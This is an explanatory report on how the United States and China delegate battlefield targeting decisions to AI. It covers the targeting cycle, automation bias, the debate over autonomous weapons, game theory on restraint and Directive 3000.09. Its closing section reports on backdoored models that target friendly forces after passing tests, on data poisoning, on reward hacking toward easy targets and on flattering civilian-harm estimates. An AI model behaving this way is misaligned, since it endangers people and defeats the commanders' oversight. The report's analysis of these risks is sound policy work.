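# Delegating battlefield decisions to AI in the United States and China: human bias and human control

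## What is being delegated, and what "bias" and "human in the loop" mean

Delegating battlefield decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving software part of the work of choosing what to attack, when, and with which weapon. The United States and China are both moving in this direction. Advocates argue that people under stress are slow, inconsistent and prone to predictable mistakes, and that software could correct them. Both governments also say that people must stay in charge. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by the US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI tools could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. But software now does much of the work that comes before a final decision.

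### One strike, step by step

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target to checking the result of an attack. For targets that appear during a battle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the most senior US officers, set out six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers also call this the "kill chain". According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing a day's scheduled air attacks, but a target that emerges without warning may leave them only minutes.

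Suppose a drone films a long truck parked under trees, and the truck may be a mobile missile launcher. US staff would probably handle the sighting in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that every US combatant command now uses, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

**Find.** Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, scan the video and put a yellow box around the truck. People decide beforehand what the sensors should look for, and an analyst reviews the label. The truck then becomes a potential target, stays under examination as an unknown, or is ruled out and perhaps added to a list of things that forces must not strike. Software does the scanning because there are too many images for people to review. A satellite company's technology chief told the Center for Strategic and International Studies,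 a Washington research institute, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images (*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). So nobody may ever look at an object that the models fail to flag.

**Fix.** Staff must establish what the truck is, exactly where it is, and how long it will remain vulnerable. Software combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A person judges whether the evidence meets the doctrinal standard for positive identification.

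**Track.** Sensors follow the truck, and if they lose it, the staff must usually fix its location again. Software keeps the shared map current, and language models can search thousands of earlier detections for patterns over time. Commanders or their staff decide whether the truck is worth a drone that others also want.

Most of the judgment falls in the **target** step. Staff check that destroying the truck would still serve the commander's objectives, and that the law and the rules of engagement (the orders limiting when forces may fire) allow it. They estimate the harm to civilians and match a weapon to the target. An algorithm can rank the available aircraft and launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Maven also carries the request up the chain of command, where someone with the authority to decide approves or refuses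 the attack.

In the **engage** step, the order goes to the unit that will fire. Its members must receive and understand the order, and they keep checking the target's identification in case the scene changes. Software can shorten this step a good deal. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, based on conversations with the company, that after a person approves the target, the system can connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet.

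**Assess.** Video feeds show the impact and the software stores the damage reports. Analysts judge whether the attack achieved its purpose and whether to recommend another.

An army can hand the steps in this sequence to machines separately and to different degrees. It could automate the first three almost entirely and still truthfully report that a person approved every strike.

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, divide the decision itself in a similar way. The three US Air Force officers break any choice into listing the alternatives, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and putting a value on each result. The best alternative is then the one with the highest expected utility:

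expected utility of an action = sum over its possible results of (probability of the result, given the action) × (value of the result)

They would give the first three parts to algorithms, with occasional human input, and leave the values to commanders. In their example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to sinking an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. That commander should be indifferent between sinking one carrier with no losses and sinking two while losing two jets, since both total 1,000 points. A commander who prefers one of these outcomes has entered the wrong numbers.

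The scheme clearly divides responsibility, but the commander's control can be weakened in two ways. First, a commander can enter the values in advance, as the three officers propose for attacks at machine speed, and so may have made the decision long before anyone sees the truck. Second, the values affect the decision only in combination with the probabilities. If software puts the chance that the truck is a launcher at 95 per cent when the evidence supports 60, a commander with sound values will still order the wrong attack.

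### What the law asks of whoever decides

The law of war imposes three basic duties on the attacker. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the first, distinction, as a rule that forces may aim attacks only at combatants, other fighters, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide an attack to verify the target as far as feasible, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it.

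Since 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense has described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Its manual, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, still permits an attack despite some doubt if decision-makers act in good faith on the information they have and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Much of that information now comes from software. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* accepts that such tools can help, for instance in estimating civilian casualties, but holds that a human must make the legal determination. It calls someone who attacks solely on the basis of the machine's output a "human rubber stamp".

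### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

An AI decision-support system, such as Maven, analyses data and proposes targets, priorities or plans, which a person accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action; ICRC (2026) and the US military use nearly the same definition. The two may contain identical technology. A vision model that marks a truck for an analyst could also guide a missile into it. The difference is whether a person must decide whether to attack after the model identifies the truck.

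Three common phrases describe that person's role, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to categories of weapon in US policy.

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. An operator picks out the truck and fires a guided missile, which then steers itself to the target.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, while a sailor watches with the means to halt it, would be an example.
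- With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. A drone might circle an area, search for anything that resembles a launcher, and dive on what it finds. People still chose the area, the time and the type of target.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this need not include human approval of each attack.

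Having a human in the loop is not always safer than having one on it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick and monitor the launch, because the flight computer holds the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible throughout. The example shows that adding human action to a process can add error, but it is limited because a catapult launch is a narrow physical problem that engineers can test repeatedly, with no enemy trying to deceive the system.

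The phrases also specify only who must act, not what that person knows or how much time they have. An operator who sees only a yellow box and has five seconds to decide is as much "in the loop" as one who has a full file and an afternoon to review it.

### Bias, noise and trust

Human bias here means error in judgment that consistently goes in the same direction. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst who has been hunting launchers all week notices the truck's long tube and overlooks the irrigation hose beside it. Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure people hear to influence their later estimates. An officer who first hears of fifty fighters in a village will tend to settle on a higher number than one who first hears of five, even if both then see the same reports. Under stress, people also tend to see what they expect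 in an ambiguous image or radar track. DeWees and colleagues add overconfidence, people's reluctance to abandon an effort they have already put a lot into, and the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind.

Noise is a different defect, namely random inconsistency. Suppose that ten civilians are in a building and four officers, working separately from the same pictures, estimate 4, 6, 6 and 8. Their average is 6, so as a group they have a bias of −4. The scatter around that average is the noise. Statisticians relate the two as follows:

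average squared error = bias² + variance

Here that gives 18 = 16 + 2, with 16 from bias and 2 from noise. A program that answered 6 every time would remove the noise, but the average squared error would fall only to 16, and every proportionality judgment that relied on the program would still undercount the civilians. Consistency is relatively easy to get from a computer, and it is weak evidence that anyone has removed a bias.

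Software can make systematic errors too, and they often come from people. The ICRC warns that decision-support systems may perpetuate or amplify biases based on age, gender, ethnicity or disability. Training data can also pass ordinary human biases on to the software.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, in severe cases despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the software puts no box around an ambulance near the truck, and nobody looks for one. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong output, such as a "launcher" label on a water tanker. Automation bias can occur even with simple technology. Users of a faulty accounting system at the UK Post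 Office trusted its figures over substantial evidence that they were wrong, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's output even when it deserves trust. Calibrated trust lies between the two, and means relying on a system only as much as its real accuracy in the situation at hand warrants. This is difficult mostly because accuracy changes with the situation. Soldiers who helped develop Maven told Probasco that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. They noticed the drop and worked with the developers to improve the algorithm. Such changes may be harder to spot in a war, because an enemy adapts on purpose and can make a system's training data unrepresentative soon after the fighting starts.

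### Who corrects whom

The case for combining people and software depends on the software correcting people's biases and people correcting the software's errors. But people may also be biased in how they judge the software.

Having a human in the loop can produce very different results, depending on how the reviewer treats the software's proposals. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are sound and 10 are mistakes. A reviewer who catches eight of the mistakes lets two through. A reviewer who is so swayed by the software's label that they catch only one lets nine through, and the review is little more than a formality. A reviewer who distrusts the software and rejects half of its proposals at random will stop about five mistakes but also discard about 45 sound targets.

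Using software to correct an analyst's bias has a similar weakness. An analyst who already believes that the truck is a launcher will readily accept a label that agrees and look hard for faults in one that does not. The software's advice would then have the least influence when the analyst's bias is strongest. The analyst and the software are also not independent checks if they rely on the same picture, since a good decoy can fool both.

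The ICRC notes that automation bias is especially pronounced under pressure. Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope for firing units that can make 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. Split evenly among a team of 20, that leaves each person 72 seconds per decision. According to Kahn and colleagues, how many mistakes a reviewer catches depends on the reviewer's experience and confidence, the system's design and how it presents information, and the organisation's training and rules. They add that workload and stress can raise or lower the number.

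## The arguments for delegating and for keeping a person

US Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, and the simplest way to do that is to let software make most of them. Advocates of delegating also argue that software would often decide better than a tired or frightened officer. Opponents doubt that software can learn enough about a war to be given that role, and some would object even if it could.

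### Speed, numbers and jammed communications

In *Algorithms of Armageddon*, retired US Navy captains Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) argue that war now often moves faster than the brain can make a good decision. They attribute past tragedies to officers not having the right information in time, and they want AI to supply it. This supports using AI to inform officers' decisions, but it supports delegating those decisions only if even a well-informed person would be too slow.

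Speed in war matters mainly relative to the enemy's. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives an example in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (Sempere and Scharre, 2025). During the US advance on Baghdad in 2003, American bombing destroyed Iraqi headquarters and radio links, so Iraqi commanders kept reacting to events that were already over. The example shows the advantage of commanding faster than the enemy, but people made the American decisions, and much of the advantage came from slowing the Iraqis down.

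Large numbers of drones create a separate problem for human control. Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in December 2025 that armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give individual orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software could coordinate 10,000 drones directly, but one officer who spent 20 seconds approving a single action by each drone would need about 56 hours.

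Jamming may be the best military reason to delegate. A drone that has lost its radio link must either act without its operator or stop being useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, accepted this argument in an April 2026 paper, but pointed out that the lost link also prevents anyone from calling the drone back. Even with jamming, a person can approve a target before launch and leave the weapon to find its way there alone, as homing missiles already do. A machine has to choose the target only when the target appears after the link is lost.

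Some writers expect all these pressures to lead to a point at which human cognition can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reported that certain thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, foresaw such a point and called it a "singularity" on the battlefield. American officers now say similar things. *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (Beagle, 2025), an essay by a US Army general, opens with a retired colonel's remark that "the speed of warfare is outpacing human cognition". Scharre thinks the change could take several decades. It has existed on a small scale since the 1980s, in air and missile defences with an automatic mode for attacks that leave people no time to respond.

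The battlefield singularity is a forecast, and it doesn't account for how much the time available for a decision varies within a war. A ship's crew may have only a few seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while a decision about whether to strike a bridge can wait until the next day. People can be far too slow for the first decision and fast enough for the second, even on the same day.

### Whether a rule beats an expert

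The claim that software would also decide better draws heavily on work by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts' predictions about individual cases with those of statistical formulas. The formulas, though often very crude, consistently matched or beat the experts, according to *Meat Versus Machines*, the first of three War Room essays from September 2024 by Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College. Overconfidence, a preference for confirming evidence, and irrelevant details mislead experts. Experts also contradict themselves when they see the same information again.

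A crude formula for the truck under the trees might give two points for its length, one for an antenna and one for having left a known missile garage, and classify anything with three or more points as a launcher. The score would not depend on whether the analyst was bored or what the analyst had been looking for all week.

Other research is more favourable to experts. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and pilots and found that they quickly match a new situation to one they remember, usually with good results. Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for work on judgment, explained the difference in findings by arguing that people can acquire reliable intuition if their environment is regular, they practise in it repeatedly, and they get prompt, clear feedback. War rarely meets any of these conditions. War Room concludes that officers' intuition in war deserves little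 trust, and that nobody should assume it will always outperform a machine.

The conclusion about officers seems right, but the same conditions limit the machine. Meehl's formulas worked because someone knew how earlier cases had turned out. If feedback from a war is too late and unclear to train an officer, it is also too poor to fit or check a formula. Hill and Gerras reply that newer AI can learn from very few examples, and that a machine can survive mistakes that would kill a soldier. Both points have some force, but even if a model can learn from a few examples, people need many known outcomes to measure how often it is right. An enemy who learns the truck formula can also evade it by removing the antenna, a problem Meehl's formulas did not have.

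### Fear, anger and the law of war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a moral case for delegation. He argues that a robot feels no fear or anger and, because it need not protect itself, can wait for more certainty before firing. The legal scholar Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, builds a similar case on psychological research into bias. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers could. He thinks weapons may soon meet this standard in combat at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city.

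Heller gives two arguments for the prediction. First, soldiers cannot rehearse the conditions that distort their judgment most, because no exercise can safely reproduce the fear of death. A machine has no such fear, so its training can resemble combat more closely, and it can train without rest. Second, much of the law depends on things anyone can see. A uniform makes a soldier a lawful target whatever the soldier intends, and soldiers surrender by raising their hands or waving a white flag. Heller grants that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

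Heller's critics answer that he compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, point out that developers often build and test existing systems on thin or unsuitable data, and that operators may approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Another critic, Bo, notes that reliable figures for human targeting errors are scarce, and that an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in a new battle. Heller replies that soldiers' training transfers no better to new battles, and that statistics on marksmanship and misidentification show how often people fail.

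Error rates for people and machines doing the same task under the same conditions, in combat or something close to it, could answer Heller's question, but neither side has them. Arkin's argument also has a gap, because a robot without anger can still serve an angry commander, who may lower the certainty required for an attack and so change the treatment of every target at once.

Schwarz and Renic also object on principle, so better figures would not end the dispute. They hold that only a human being can understand the moral weight of killing, and that the laws of war assume a human agent. Heller thinks it would be wrong to refuse a weapon on those grounds if it spared civilians. Readers can test which side they are on by asking whether they would still forbid a machine that killed half as many civilians as soldiers would.

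### Scarce data, deception and the choice of goals

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay accept that machines predict well but still expect war to need more human judgment. They define prediction as filling in missing information, such as whether a truck is a launcher, and judgment as deciding what the possible results are worth. They compare the two to bread and butter, because people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. Similarly, when predictions become easier to get, people have more choices to make about what to do with them. Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish four cases, based on the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment.

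| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies its target |
| **Goals hard to weigh** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Targeting can fall into any of the four categories. A ship's crew trying to stop incoming missiles in open water, with years of radar recordings to draw on, has clear goals and fairly good data. An officer deciding whether to hit a commander in a block of flats on one informant's word lacks both.

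The authors expect automation where people can state their goals in advance, so that one judgment at the top of an organisation applies to many cases. DeWees and colleagues' scheme depends on stating goals this way, since a commander enters the value of a carrier or a jet before the battle. Orders in a crisis are often vaguer. Scharre gives the example of telling soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. A person can make sense of that order, but he doubts that an AI system would. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that language models can take in a good deal of context, including the stakes. Her objection weakens the claim that machines cannot interpret a vague order, but greater intelligence does not settle who has the right to decide how many civilian deaths a launcher is worth.

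In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) also argues that the data are so often poor because commercial AI developed amid frequent transactions, enforceable contracts and plentiful records, and war has little of any of these. He revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. The shield's software would have had to tell warheads from decoys that nobody had seen before, and the enemy could change both on the day of the attack. No realistic test was possible. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, but the battle Parnas envisaged would have lasted 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs.

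Parnas's argument is strongest for a short war with no second chance. In a longer war, developers can learn from failures. ARI recounts that Maven's vision models, whose early training data came mainly from Afghanistan, were of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine. Developers then added new satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. They could respond because people had noticed the failure, which nobody would have done if a weapon had been acting alone.

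Enemies will cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have stuck tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign, and an enemy who corrupted the training data could build that mistake into the system. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, adds that intelligence services often lack the data needed to foresee a surprise attack, and that hostile AI may spoof the data they do have. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to change the problem if an AI gets good at solving it.

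People also fall for decoys, but a person may have information the software lacks, such as that yesterday's apparent launchers were plywood decoys.

### Who answers for the result

Someone must be able to explain an attack afterwards and, if it was unlawful, face punishment. Heller regards an autonomous weapon as a tool, since people decide what kinds of target it may attack. Schwarz and Renic reply that those people cannot know in advance which particular targets it will hit. They compare the weapon with a soldier who fires into a wood to find out whether anyone is there. The soldier also does not know who may die, but understands what the shot may do and can take responsibility for it.

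The disagreement is about how much of an attack a person must foresee to be responsible for it. A commander can foresee far more when sending a weapon into an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes than when sending the same weapon over a town for a day. Putting a person in the loop solves the problem only if that person learns enough to refuse an attack, because otherwise they can be blamed for it without having had any real control over it.

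### Whether adding a person helps

In the second War College essay, Hill and Gerras argue against the compromise that most officials favour, in which AI advises and people decide. Its supporters, they say, reason that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so together they have more abilities than either alone and will therefore perform better. Hill and Gerras reject the last step because a team can have every ability it needs and still fail if some members cannot keep up with the others.

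They illustrate this with an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. When they fall behind, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, blouses and hats. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders a faster belt.

Officers facing an endless stream of proposed targets would, the essay predicts, improvise in three ways.

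- They bundle decisions, for instance by approving "all launchers in this valley" in place of 40 separate targets. The official record still shows a human in the loop.
- They defer to the software. An Israeli intelligence officer who used a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza reported spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".
- They change the settings without permission, so that fewer decisions reach them or each one comes with less information.

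Each improvisation clears the backlog but also hides it from superiors, who may then ask for more speed. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to limit harm to people might choose more compassionately than an officer with an AI adviser. They cite a hiring experiment in which people judged applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. Hiring is very different from targeting, so the experiment is only weak evidence.

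Several people have replied to the essay, some only indirectly. One reader asked whether an AI would know that jamming had made its weapon miss. Another feared that governments would use the machine as an excuse. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, two of the authors' colleagues, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, draw on repeated wargames to argue that AI is good at processing data and speeding up work but cannot command. They add that it may hurry people into decisions that succeed tactically but are disastrous strategically. The Canadian think tank CIGI objects to the standard itself in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, which warns against confusing a military advantage with a better decision.

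Like Hill and Gerras, ARI observes that hurried supervisors approve recommendations without scrutiny, and it concludes that the law should give them more time. It proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. ARI relies partly on a laboratory study of car drivers, and it concedes that even within ten seconds an operator cannot really assess and override a recommendation.

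The essay makes a good case that human review at machine speed will often be worthless. But the claim that the machine should decide alone also needs evidence that it does better alone, and the essay has none yet. In the last essay of the series, Hill and Gerras (2024) in effect accept the need for such evidence, since they want AI to perform well against the best human experts in realistic tests before it takes over.

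### A thousand proposed targets

The earlier example of 100 proposed targets left out the time review takes. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that software proposes 900 valid targets and 100 wrong ones. A careful reviewer spends five minutes on each, catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, and mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the valid ones. A hurried reviewer averages 20 seconds a target, examines only one in ten, with the same skill, and approves the rest unseen.

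| Illustrative figures | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Targets really examined | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong targets rejected | 80 | 8 |
| Valid targets rejected | 90 | 9 |
| Targets approved | 830 | 983 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 20 (2.4%) | 92 (9.4%) |
| Time taken | 83 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours 33 minutes |

With no review, 10 per cent of the attacks would be wrong. The hurried reviewer brings that down to 9.4 per cent, and even this overstates the improvement, because five and a half hours would allow five minutes each for only 66 of the 100 targets.

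The careful reviewer prevents 80 wrong attacks but also 90 valid ones. That trade looks excellent if the wrong targets are family homes and the valid ones are empty trucks, but worse if the valid ones are launchers about to fire on a city. Some valid targets will also move during the 83 hours the review takes. Seven careful reviewers could finish the list in one twelve-hour shift, though, so an army short of time can try adding reviewers before it removes them.

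If decoys that fool the software also fool the careful reviewer, the reviewer might catch only 40 of the 100 wrong targets. Of the 870 targets approved, 60 would then be wrong, or 6.9 per cent. Software acting alone would match the careful reviewer's original error rate of 2.4 per cent if it made 24 mistakes in 1,000 proposals instead of 100. This is a concrete form of Heller's test, although the error rate to beat depends on which reviewer the army would actually employ.

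### Two games about a rival

Hill and Gerras argue in a podcast for War Room that a military that slows its AI to human speed will lose. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, said much the same: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Hill and Gerras (2024) appeal to "simple game theory" to argue that Russia and China will feel compelled to develop AI that makes lethal decisions, but they do not specify the game.

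In one version, the United States and China each choose whether to keep human checks on attacks or delegate them to software. The payoffs are illustrative, and the first number in each cell is the American payoff.

| | China keeps checks | China delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets more by delegating whether or not China delegates. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China keeps its checks, and 2 instead of 1 if China delegates. China's position is identical. In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both therefore delegate and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both kept their checks.

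Now suppose delegation can lead to accidents, such as attacks on friendly forces or unintended escalation. If an accident lowers the payoff by 10 points and has a 15 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is 1.5 points, and the payoff for delegating alone falls from 4 to 2.5.

| | China keeps checks | China delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **US delegates** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

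A country whose rival keeps its checks now does best to keep its own, since 3 is more than 2.5. But a country whose rival delegates should still delegate. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that the rival will keep its checks, restraint pays when

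3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

Each country must therefore be more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. A promise between them could help a great deal if each believed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced promise would change nothing, because each side would gain by breaking it.

Which game describes the real situation depends first on whether the expected loss from accidents exceeds the advantage of delegating alone. That advantage is one point in these tables, so a 10-point accident outweighs it once the probability is above 10 per cent. The stag hunt also assumes that the 2 points for mutual delegation already allow for accidents. If they do not, subtracting the same 1.5 points leaves mutual delegation worth only 0.5, and keeping checks is the better choice whatever the rival does. Scharre's worry about a "flash war" supports the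 lower figure. Trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes, and exchanges can respond by halting trading, but two armies have no outside authority that can stop the fighting.

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, observes that a military cannot reveal a capability that depends on surprise without helping its rival to counter it. Human checks are especially hard to verify from outside, because a missile that waits for approval may look exactly like one that does not. Each country may therefore be unable to raise the other's estimate of *p* above two-thirds, even if both would prefer restraint. Secrecy also makes it harder to sustain cooperation through repeated play, the usual solution to the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, a country that breaches gains one point once and then loses one point in every later round if its rival retaliates, but the rival has to notice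 the breach first.

Leaders also act on the payoffs they believe in. A general who agrees with Kendall believes he faces a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true accident rate, and Scharre notes that militaries never really know what works until they fight. Leaders can also make different choices for different tasks. Automatic missile defence at sea offers a large advantage and endangers few civilians, whereas attacks on buildings in a town often allow hours for review and can kill many people if the software is wrong. Pressure to automate ship defence is therefore weak evidence that either country must let AI choose which buildings to bomb.

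## What US policy documents require

US policy is already more lenient toward automatic ship defence than toward most other uses of autonomous weapons. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. But the directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department's leaders can rewrite it.

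### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines obscure terms such as "state transition matrix" but does not define this phrase. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the phrase as still lacking a clear definition.

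The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) interprets human judgment as involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. A person can exercise it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then choose its targets alone. Suppose an officer studies a valley, concludes that no civilian trucks are using it, and sends in a drone to hunt for missile launchers for 20 minutes. On this reading, the officer has exercised judgment even without seeing the target that the drone destroys.

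A flexible standard can cover both missile defence and planned strikes, but the directive sets no minimum for the time or information a person must have. It also requires only that the design allow judgment, not that anyone use it.

The policy also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. A drone assigned 20 minutes would therefore breach the policy if it kept searching for targets after that without new instructions. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions off.

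The Department of Defense sets no numerical standard for how reliable a weapon must be. It wants unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Heller would approve an autonomous weapon only if it complied with the law at least as well as soldiers could. The directive contains no such comparison, so a weapon could pass without anyone having measured how soldiers perform at the same task. Its AI principles do call for steps to minimise unintended bias in AI. For automation bias, the nearest safeguard is a check that the training and controls allow operators to exercise judgment, but there is no measure of, for example, how many wrong targets those operators catch.

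### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons escape

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces can use them in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials consider, among other things, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test results or plans, and a legal review.

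| Example | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An officer selects the truck and a missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous weapon | Not required |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Supervised autonomous weapon for local defence | Not required |
| A drone searches a valley for anything that resembles a launcher | Autonomous weapon | Required twice |
| Maven puts the truck at the top of a list | Not a weapon system | The directive does not apply |

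The exemption for local defence covers bases with people on them and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles. A similar exemption covers the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels. Both apply only if the weapon targets objects, not people, and an operator can intervene. A gun that fired automatically at soldiers storming a base would therefore need senior review. Weapons such as jammers, which use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, are also exempt.

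Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how narrowly a person has chosen the target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as one. Hill and Gerras predicted that overloaded officers would approve targets in bundles, such as "all launchers in this valley". The weapon is still semi-autonomous if the officer means six launchers seen on a screen, but autonomous if the officer means any launcher that turns up, even if the order and the missile are the same.

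Software changes can also trigger a new review, but only if the algorithm, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive gives no test for "substantially", which is awkward for software that developers update often. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver clause sets no time limit, but it does not waive the basic requirement on human judgment or the duty to obey the law of war.

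The 2023 revision made this process easier to follow. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart, ethical principles and a working group, but that experts saw no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The 2023 text still appears to be in force. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, listed no later version in June 2026, and in July Tan (2026) was still calling for updated definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it does not require public notice.

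### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that this leaves a serious gap. Decision-support systems have attracted little scrutiny because a person still makes the decision, but in their view the software has already shaped that decision by the time it reaches that person.

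The directive's glossary treats a weapon that picks out possible targets for its operator, or ranks the ones selected, as semi-autonomous. The rules on testing, training and controls apply to a ranking algorithm built into a missile launcher, but not to the same algorithm running on a headquarters computer, even if an officer passes the result to the launcher's crew.

The memo describes several ways such software could go wrong. An enemy might corrupt its training data, or plant a hidden trigger that makes a model target friendly forces after behaving normally in tests. A model rewarded for confirmed targets might learn to prefer easy ones of little value. It might also give commanders a low estimate of civilian harm because they want one. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models, which is a good reason to test military systems for them. But the memo gives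 no figures for how often they occur in targeting software.

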